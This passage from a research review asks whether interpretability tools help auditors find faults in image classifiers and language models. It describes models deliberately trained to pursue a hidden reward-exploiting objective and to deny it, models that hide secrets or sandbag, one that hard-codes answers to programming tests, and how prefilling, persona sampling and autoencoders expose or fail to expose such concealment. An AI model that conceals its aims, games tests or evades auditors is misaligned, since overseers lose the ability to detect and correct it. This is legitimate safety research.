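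They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated each model from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). The median rating of the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected models with mislabelled training data or randomised weights more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. The researchers caution that the testers may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds themselves.

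In both of those studies, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user does not. They trained networks to rely on a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they took images that it did not assign to class $j$, added the signal, and measured

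$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr[\,\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal}\mid \text{answer was not } j \text{ without it}\,]$$

A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The heat maps distinguished these networks much less clearly. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the faulty network and 0.46 to 0.61 on a sound network that did not use the tag. For dogs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 on the faulty network and 0.76 on the sound one, so its maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network was not using it. None of the methods could reliably show that a network depended on blur.

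The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
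| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. That rating is more cautious, but none of these groups clearly rejected the model. The only group that clearly rejected it had been told about the shortcuts and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

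These results make sense given what each method needs from its user. A user has to name a concept before a concept-based method can score it. A heat map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. If 1% of images have a tag, ten chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one tagged image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a better chance because a fifth of their horse pictures had a tag, so ten random horse pictures would include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. Blur is even harder to find, because a heat map that highlights the background doesn't show which property of the background matters.

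A user who already suspects the tag can choose the right images or concept, and the explanation may then confirm the suspicion. But that user could also paste the tag onto a few hundred images and count how many answers change. This measure, the spurious score, only requires querying the model. Explanations of this kind are therefore most useful when the user already suspects the fault, and in that case a simple black-box test would work better.

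*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect a signal nobody knew about in advance, and proposes a common measure for comparing methods in such cases. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a person reading the explanation may still overlook it, as happened with the aeroplanes.

### People who can see how a model works

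Heat maps are an imperfect guide to a network, but some models are simple enough to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see how such a model works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

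In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although everyone would have done better by following them. Participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't.

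The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.003$). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, found a difference of about 0.34. In both experiments, people who saw the formula also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The researchers think information overload probably explains why showing the formula did harm. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. A program can produce such a note from the inputs alone, without explaining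 the model.

The participants were laypeople judging one prediction at a time, which differs from validating a model before release. A developer with the same formula could take the time to check what it predicts for an apartment with three bathrooms. Still, the experiments show that making a model transparent does not guarantee that its users will catch the mistakes that validation missed.

Studies of clinicians have found similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen measured whether adding explanations to an AI system's advice improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, and only two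 of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

The results for wrong advice are more relevant to catching faults, and they conflict. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the system less when it explained wrong advice, as they should if explanations are to work as a safeguard. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, a 2025 paper, calls the first effect the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates undeserved trust. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, also from 2025, found that seeing the AI's explanation moved laypeople reading radiology reports towards the right answer on some questions that both they and the AI had got wrong.

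### When reading a model has worked

In the successful cases, people had little to inspect. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of the same type that used 3,956 facts about each patient to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, and at one minute per term, a doctor would need about 74 hours to check them all. The researchers looked at the six most important terms for each of three patients. They suggest sorting terms by importance, which makes sense for understanding a prediction but could leave a fault that affects few people near the bottom of the list. The program that grouped heat maps reduced the work by giving people a few groups to examine rather than thousands of images.

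The reader also had to know the subject. A caption is obviously not part of a horse, but only someone with medical knowledge would question the graph for chronic lung disease. In one of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not others. In another study, however, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

Most importantly, the reader had some idea of what would be implausible, which is a weaker requirement than suspecting a particular fault. Nobody had to suspect asthma in advance, because a doctor can read a list of 46 facts and say whether most of them should raise or lower the risk of death. The participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had no such list. An image has thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and few people would think to check whether a dog classifier depends on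 blur.

Even with a list, a reader will catch only faults that look wrong. Suppose intensive care had been a little less effective, so that pneumonia patients with asthma died slightly more often than others. The asthma graph would have shown a small increase in risk, and a doctor checking the direction of each effect would probably have approved it. But the model would still have greatly underestimated the danger of sending those patients home.

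## Do interpretability tools help auditors find behaviour planted in language models?

An auditor of a chatbot has no equivalent of the list of 46 facts that a doctor can go through to check a pneumonia model. The fault may be a hidden aim that produces dozens of odd habits with nothing obvious in common. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the auditing game mentioned earlier, in which four teams of researchers looked for such an aim.

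### The hidden objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that had learned about these mistakes could get high scores for bad answers.

Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 by training it on AI-written documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new mistakes introduced only during testing. These habits had nothing in common except that the model had been taught that reward models score them highly, so the researchers could be confident that it was pursuing high scores. At first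 it admitted this freely, so they also trained it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise the admission.

The auditing teams did not know how their colleagues had trained the model. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 habits. The team had to explain what caused that habit and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

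Three of the four teams found the planted behaviour. The teams' methods included cataloguing the model's strange answers, asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues. When the opening looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. Some teams also used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active. The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes, after which a team could read the list or ask the model for it.

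The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model mistakes.

The team that failed was the only one without the training data. The successful teams had access to both the data and the model's internals, so their success does not show how much the internals helped. To measure that, the organisers would have needed several teams with the data but not the internals, and several with the internals but not the data, since a single team may succeed just because it has an unusually good member. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

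After the game, researchers who knew the answer replaced the sparse autoencoder with semantic search, which ranks training documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. Semantic search found the incriminating documents just as well when they used the winning team's prompt as the query. The prompt and the documents both discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the winning team may not have needed to look inside the model.

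In another test, the researchers started from the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes. When they searched the training data using its chocolate omelette recipe, they found only more recipes. But some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model mistakes, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. However, the researchers already knew which features would be suspicious, and Anthropic concluded that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

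The later analysis also supported a black-box technique called user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation. The researchers had trained the model to conceal its hidden aim only when it spoke as the assistant. When it wrote both sides, the simulated user eventually asked directly about that aim.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays this game using tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. Unlike human auditors, the agent can play many times. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

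If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed about 43% of the time. But someone still has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The researchers also developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so its measured success rate may be too high.

They found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interpretability result depended on the autoencoder's training data. Agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about reward models. A developer can train an autoencoder on its own model's data, but it may still have no feature for an idea that rarely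 appears there.

The same project produced a black-box agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other test models, but people had to review many suspicious transcripts.

### Getting models to reveal secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box tools more directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions in its prompt that were encoded in Base64, a simple text encoding. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender.

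A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, saw one exchange with a model trained to keep a secret, plus the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. Many of the models' ordinary answers contained clues, and in most settings white-box tools helped the auditor guess correctly more often. The same tools gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, which had no secret, so the useful information came from the training that instilled the secret.

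Black-box tools did better than white-box tools when the auditor asked for the secret directly. With prefilling or user persona sampling, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools also did better than giving the auditor only the question and answer, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret when it refuses. No tool worked well on the secret word, although prefilling improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

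Both successful black-box tools require control over the exact text the model continues, which many public chatbots don't allow. A developer testing its own model has that control. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* removed that advantage and tested many more models. The 56 models described earlier were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to behave as a fictitious assistant. Some of the 14 hidden behaviours were easy to see, but others appeared only in particular situations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

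For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. The milder form of concealment training used examples of good denials, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. They report that before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test conversations and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%. After the stronger form, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

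The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. In its default configuration it could only chat with the audited model, and it found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. Adding prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, in which the audited model continues raw text, made almost no difference, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%.

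The same three techniques did much better with scaffolding, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them on the model under investigation and returned the results. Success rates rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user persona sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger concealment training.

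The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table shows how they changed the investigator's average success rate compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Milder | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
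| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average change across all 56 is close to zero. Much of the poor result comes from one tool, steering the model towards honesty, which reduced success to 22.3%. Steering often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The other four tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone but well below the scaffolded black-box tools.

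Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents, with the milder concealment training, was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The last two are black-box tools, so a developer who had them would not have needed the autoencoder. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so all of these figures may be somewhat inflated.

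No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the investigator found this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. When the model wrote users' messages, some of the users it invented worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies.

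*AuditBench* does not show whether access to internals is less useful than black-box access, because the two kinds of tool also differed in how far the investigator could direct them. The investigator could give the scaffolded black-box tools a hint about what to try next. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always returned results for the same 50 generic prompts, so the investigator could not use them to examine an odd answer. A fairer test would let the investigator choose the prompts for both kinds of tool.

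### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the tool-to-agent gap, described earlier, by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour to judge whether each tool's output pointed towards it. They then looked into why the investigator had not made better use of good evidence.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator had prefilling, it often began the model's answer with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

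A tool could also draw attention away from better methods. One black-box tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the model. With these summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. It got better at finding models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding those that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

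In other cases, the investigator saw the evidence but did not work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was cheating. The judge, which knew the answer, easily saw the connection.

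Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and a better investigator might close some of this gap. But stronger investigators would probably also get more from chat and black-box tools, so the added benefit of interpretability tools could grow or shrink. Researchers have to measure it again with each new generation of auditors.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in text that an auditor can read directly. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under investigation, receives one of that model's activations, $h$, in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, receives only that description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of $h$. Training reduces the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2$.

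The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since researchers can compare its output with the correct answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

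Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs $\bar h$ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early attempts produced garbled text. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when they reworded the descriptions, shuffled the points or translated them into French, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text.

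The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affected the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. About half the time, the model then wrote a line whose rhyme matched the edited description. However, the descriptions often include false statements.

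Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the tool to an agent auditing the model with the hidden objective. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the planted documents, which described a fictitious Oxford study of reward models. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. An audit succeeded only if the agent's report showed that the model knew its behaviour exploited documented mistakes in reward models.

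In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that linked the chocolate to known reward-model mistakes. The difference in success rates is the clearest evidence that an interpretability tool helped auditors of this model, because they could not have found the answer by searching the training data.

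How much natural language autoencoders helped depended on what else auditors could use. They also helped auditors who could search all of the training data. But when auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the planted documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoders added nothing. These auditors did better than those with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. They mainly helped auditors connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

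The researchers had some help that an ordinary auditor would lack, because they read activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model mistakes. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the earlier rules gave too little. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

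An auditor with a 3% success rate needs a little over four independent runs to match the chance of success from one run at 12%. If an audit with the autoencoder takes more than about four times as much compute as one without it, the developer could get a similar chance of at least one correct report by running more ordinary audits. Training an autoencoder for the open model Gemma-3-27B took 16 specialised processors a day and a half. Describing 50 activations then takes about 25,000 tokens, as many as the *AuditBench* investigator could write in a whole run.

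More training does not necessarily make the tool better for audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become less likely to reveal when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that the verbaliser may have dropped this information to make room for details that helped reconstruction more.

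They also found that Qwen3-8B could identify a book's period, an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age group more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Its activations therefore contained information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so in cases like these an auditor could have a stronger model read the text instead.

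### Why planted behaviour may be easy to read

All of these experiments used planted behaviours, which researchers often train into a model with a small, repetitive set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can leave obvious traces, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

They took 10,000 random web texts and ran each through the model before and after the narrow training. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average change in activations:

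$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{before}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the texts and $N$ is 10,000. Changes that vary from text to text tend to cancel in the average, leaving the changes common to all of them. The researchers converted this average into words and also used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

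Researchers tested an agent on 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad habits. When the agent had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. With the activation differences but no questions, it did so in 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so in 39%.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do slightly better on them by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed this constant signal, all three models they examined got worse at predicting the narrow training data. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the signal came from overfitting.

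The traces were weaker when the training data were more varied. When the data included one unrelated document for every document about the planted facts, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject, although the models also learned the facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. A tool that finds a flaw produced by narrow training may therefore miss one that developed during ordinary training.

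This problem initially affected the secret-word experiment. Cywiński and colleagues report that the training data in an earlier draft included no unrelated conversations, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective. They later added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, and the results described above come from the corrected models. The same problem may partly explain why white-box tools did best on the *AuditBench* models trained on documents. But those models were also easier for black-box tools, so overfitting in the activations is probably not the whole explanation.

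Some tools also depend on a clean model for comparison. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) discusses a study by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, who found that activation oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. They tested a worst case in which the planted behaviour was fully developed. They did not establish whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model could audit a later one. As with the image trojans, a developer may have no version known to be free of the fault.

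Comparing outputs may be enough when auditors also have a version of the model without the planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, without using their activations. In a model with the 52 reward-model mistakes, the method revealed tokens related to several of them, such as "Perl" for a preference for scripts in that programming language. On Spanish text, it revealed words for colours, which matched one of the five mistakes that the original researchers had held back from training.

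Even a perfect result on a planted flaw may depend on evidence the auditor already has. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote one of three causes, such as a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking compared ordinary transcripts with ones in which the model was already promoting its cause, so anyone who read the promotional transcripts would have seen the dessert's name.

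### If the concealment were real

Tests on planted flaws may overstate how well black-box tools work too. Prefilling and user persona sampling succeed when a model has learned to keep a secret only in its usual role as the assistant. A model more strongly inclined to conceal something might keep the secret however the auditor starts the conversation. Its activations could then be more useful than in these experiments, if they contain the information in a form the tools can read. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets that arise during normal training may be spread more widely through a network and so be harder to extract. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so a tool that relies on verbal descriptions could miss it.

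The available evidence suggests that stronger concealment makes both black-box and interpretability tools less useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the models hiding their abilities. On the *AuditBench* models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better.

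## Do the tools predict failures that nobody planted?

An auditor looking for a planted flaw can search a model's activations for concepts unrelated to the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep the word "moon" secret, activations related to the moon may appear just before the model answers a question about cooking, which gives the auditor a clue. Karvonen and colleagues note that this simple strategy has often worked on models with planted behaviours.

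A failure that arises in ordinary training may leave no such anomaly. Its cause is often an unremarkable part of the prompt, such as a variable name, and the activations will reflect everything else in the prompt too. The auditor then has to work out which of many expected concepts caused the failure. Ordinary training may also leave none of the constant traces that revealed the model trained on false facts about baking.

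### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE for their prediction study, described earlier. In the main test, they sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then edited each prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

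The misread programming function mentioned earlier shows how an investigation works. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9, apparently because it was misled by parameter names that suggest a range. Neutral names such as "a" and "b" nearly eliminated the error, but the error rate was still 57% with "upper" and "lower" and 20% with "range" and "offset". The investigator also tested other explanations, and Gemma still made the error in 93% of responses when it saw the function without the surrounding code, and in 73% when a comment explained what each parameter did.

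The researchers took 1,294 claims about Gemma from such experiments. Each claim stated that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred, and about half were true. The predictor, a language model, judged each claim from the original conversation, and in some runs it could also call one interpretability tool up to five times. The table shows the AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

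| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma or varied the number of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the instructions for using the tools, without success.

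To find out why, the researchers examined the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself. But the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of the 479 (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. The predictor could already get most of this information from the conversation, so adding the clues raised its AUC by only 0.001.

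The descriptions did change some predictions, usually towards "no effect". The autoencoder's descriptions lowered the predictor's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In another case, Gemma recommended using a model that cannot generate text as a chatbot. The descriptions contained nothing about this limitation, and the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help.

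The test excluded steering and other interventions, because a predictor that could change the model's activations could approximate the experiment whose result it had to predict. This leaves out an important part of interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats intervention as the best available standard for checking an explanation. Nobody knows how high a read-only tool could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. All three tools read activations, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require analysing the weights.

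The choice of behaviours matters more for validation. Each one occurred in at least 30% of responses and had a cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would never have entered the test. Investigating behaviours this common with black-box methods also costs only about $1.90 each in fees for the investigating model, so a tool could save little even if it worked. Karvonen and colleagues see the result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, such as determining whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested affected its behaviour. It is weak evidence about those cases, because in their test the cause was always in the text that the predictor had read.

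### When the conversation does not settle the question

Denamganaï (2026) makes this point mathematically in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. A model computes its activations from the conversation and its fixed weights. If the conversation settles a question, the activations cannot contain more information about the answer than the conversation does. Tools that read activations can therefore help most with questions the conversation leaves open, such as whether a hint caused the model's answer.

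Bazzani and Mossing tested this by giving Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, it might have followed the square or not known the answer. The researchers found out which by asking the question again without the misleading mark. A judge then tried to tell the two cases apart by reading a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the last square.

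Bazzani and Mossing also tried to improve the autoencoder. They gave it activations from 28 layers instead of one, added information from earlier in the text, and rewarded accurate statements during a short final phase of training. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had only made the descriptions vaguer. The improved version did better on most of their tests. Its descriptions contained fewer false statements about the text and were better at revealing when a book was written. But it was no better at detecting the influence of hints. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

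Denamganaï's results point to a different explanation, at least for the two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. A linear probe trained on activations from just before the model answered could often distinguish answers caused by the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. Its AUC was 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma on two sets of questions. Yet none of the 1,095 autoencoder descriptions from the same position mentioned a hint, and judges who read them did little better than judges who read descriptions of other activations.

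A probe could get some of this accuracy by detecting correct answers, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. When Denamganaï removed this shortcut on one set of questions, the probe's AUC for Qwen was still 0.84, although the 95% interval was wide (0.67 to 0.96). The activations therefore seem to have contained information that the autoencoder left out.

An autoencoder's training objective allows this. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly explaining it. Denamganaï tested this with short accounts of real conversations, mixed with versions in which one or two details were false. A judge who read the conversation ranked the true account above a false one 99.9% of the time. A judge who read only the autoencoder's description did so 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% when the description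 came from a different conversation. The description therefore supplied about 12% of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{0.615-0.563}{1-0.563}\approx 0.12$$

The figure for Gemma was about 25%. When the false accounts described entirely different conversations, the judge reading Qwen's descriptions chose correctly 85.7% of the time. The judge could identify a conversation's topic from the descriptions but could rarely use them to settle a detail.

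Descriptions of a model's activations may reveal some failures even when they capture only a broad theme. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that lacked information needed to complete them. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Under the same scoring, about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts were false alarms.

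Averaging the activations across a fabricated passage made the autoencoder more likely to reveal the fabrication, which could reduce the work of checking long transcripts. Averaging also made it worse at revealing secret words, because that information was concentrated at one position. The fabrication results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the autoencoder. A developer who has records of what each tool returned could instead search for reported facts that are missing from those records. The experiment did not include this black-box check, so it does not measure how much the autoencoder adds to it.

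### Probes and attention patterns

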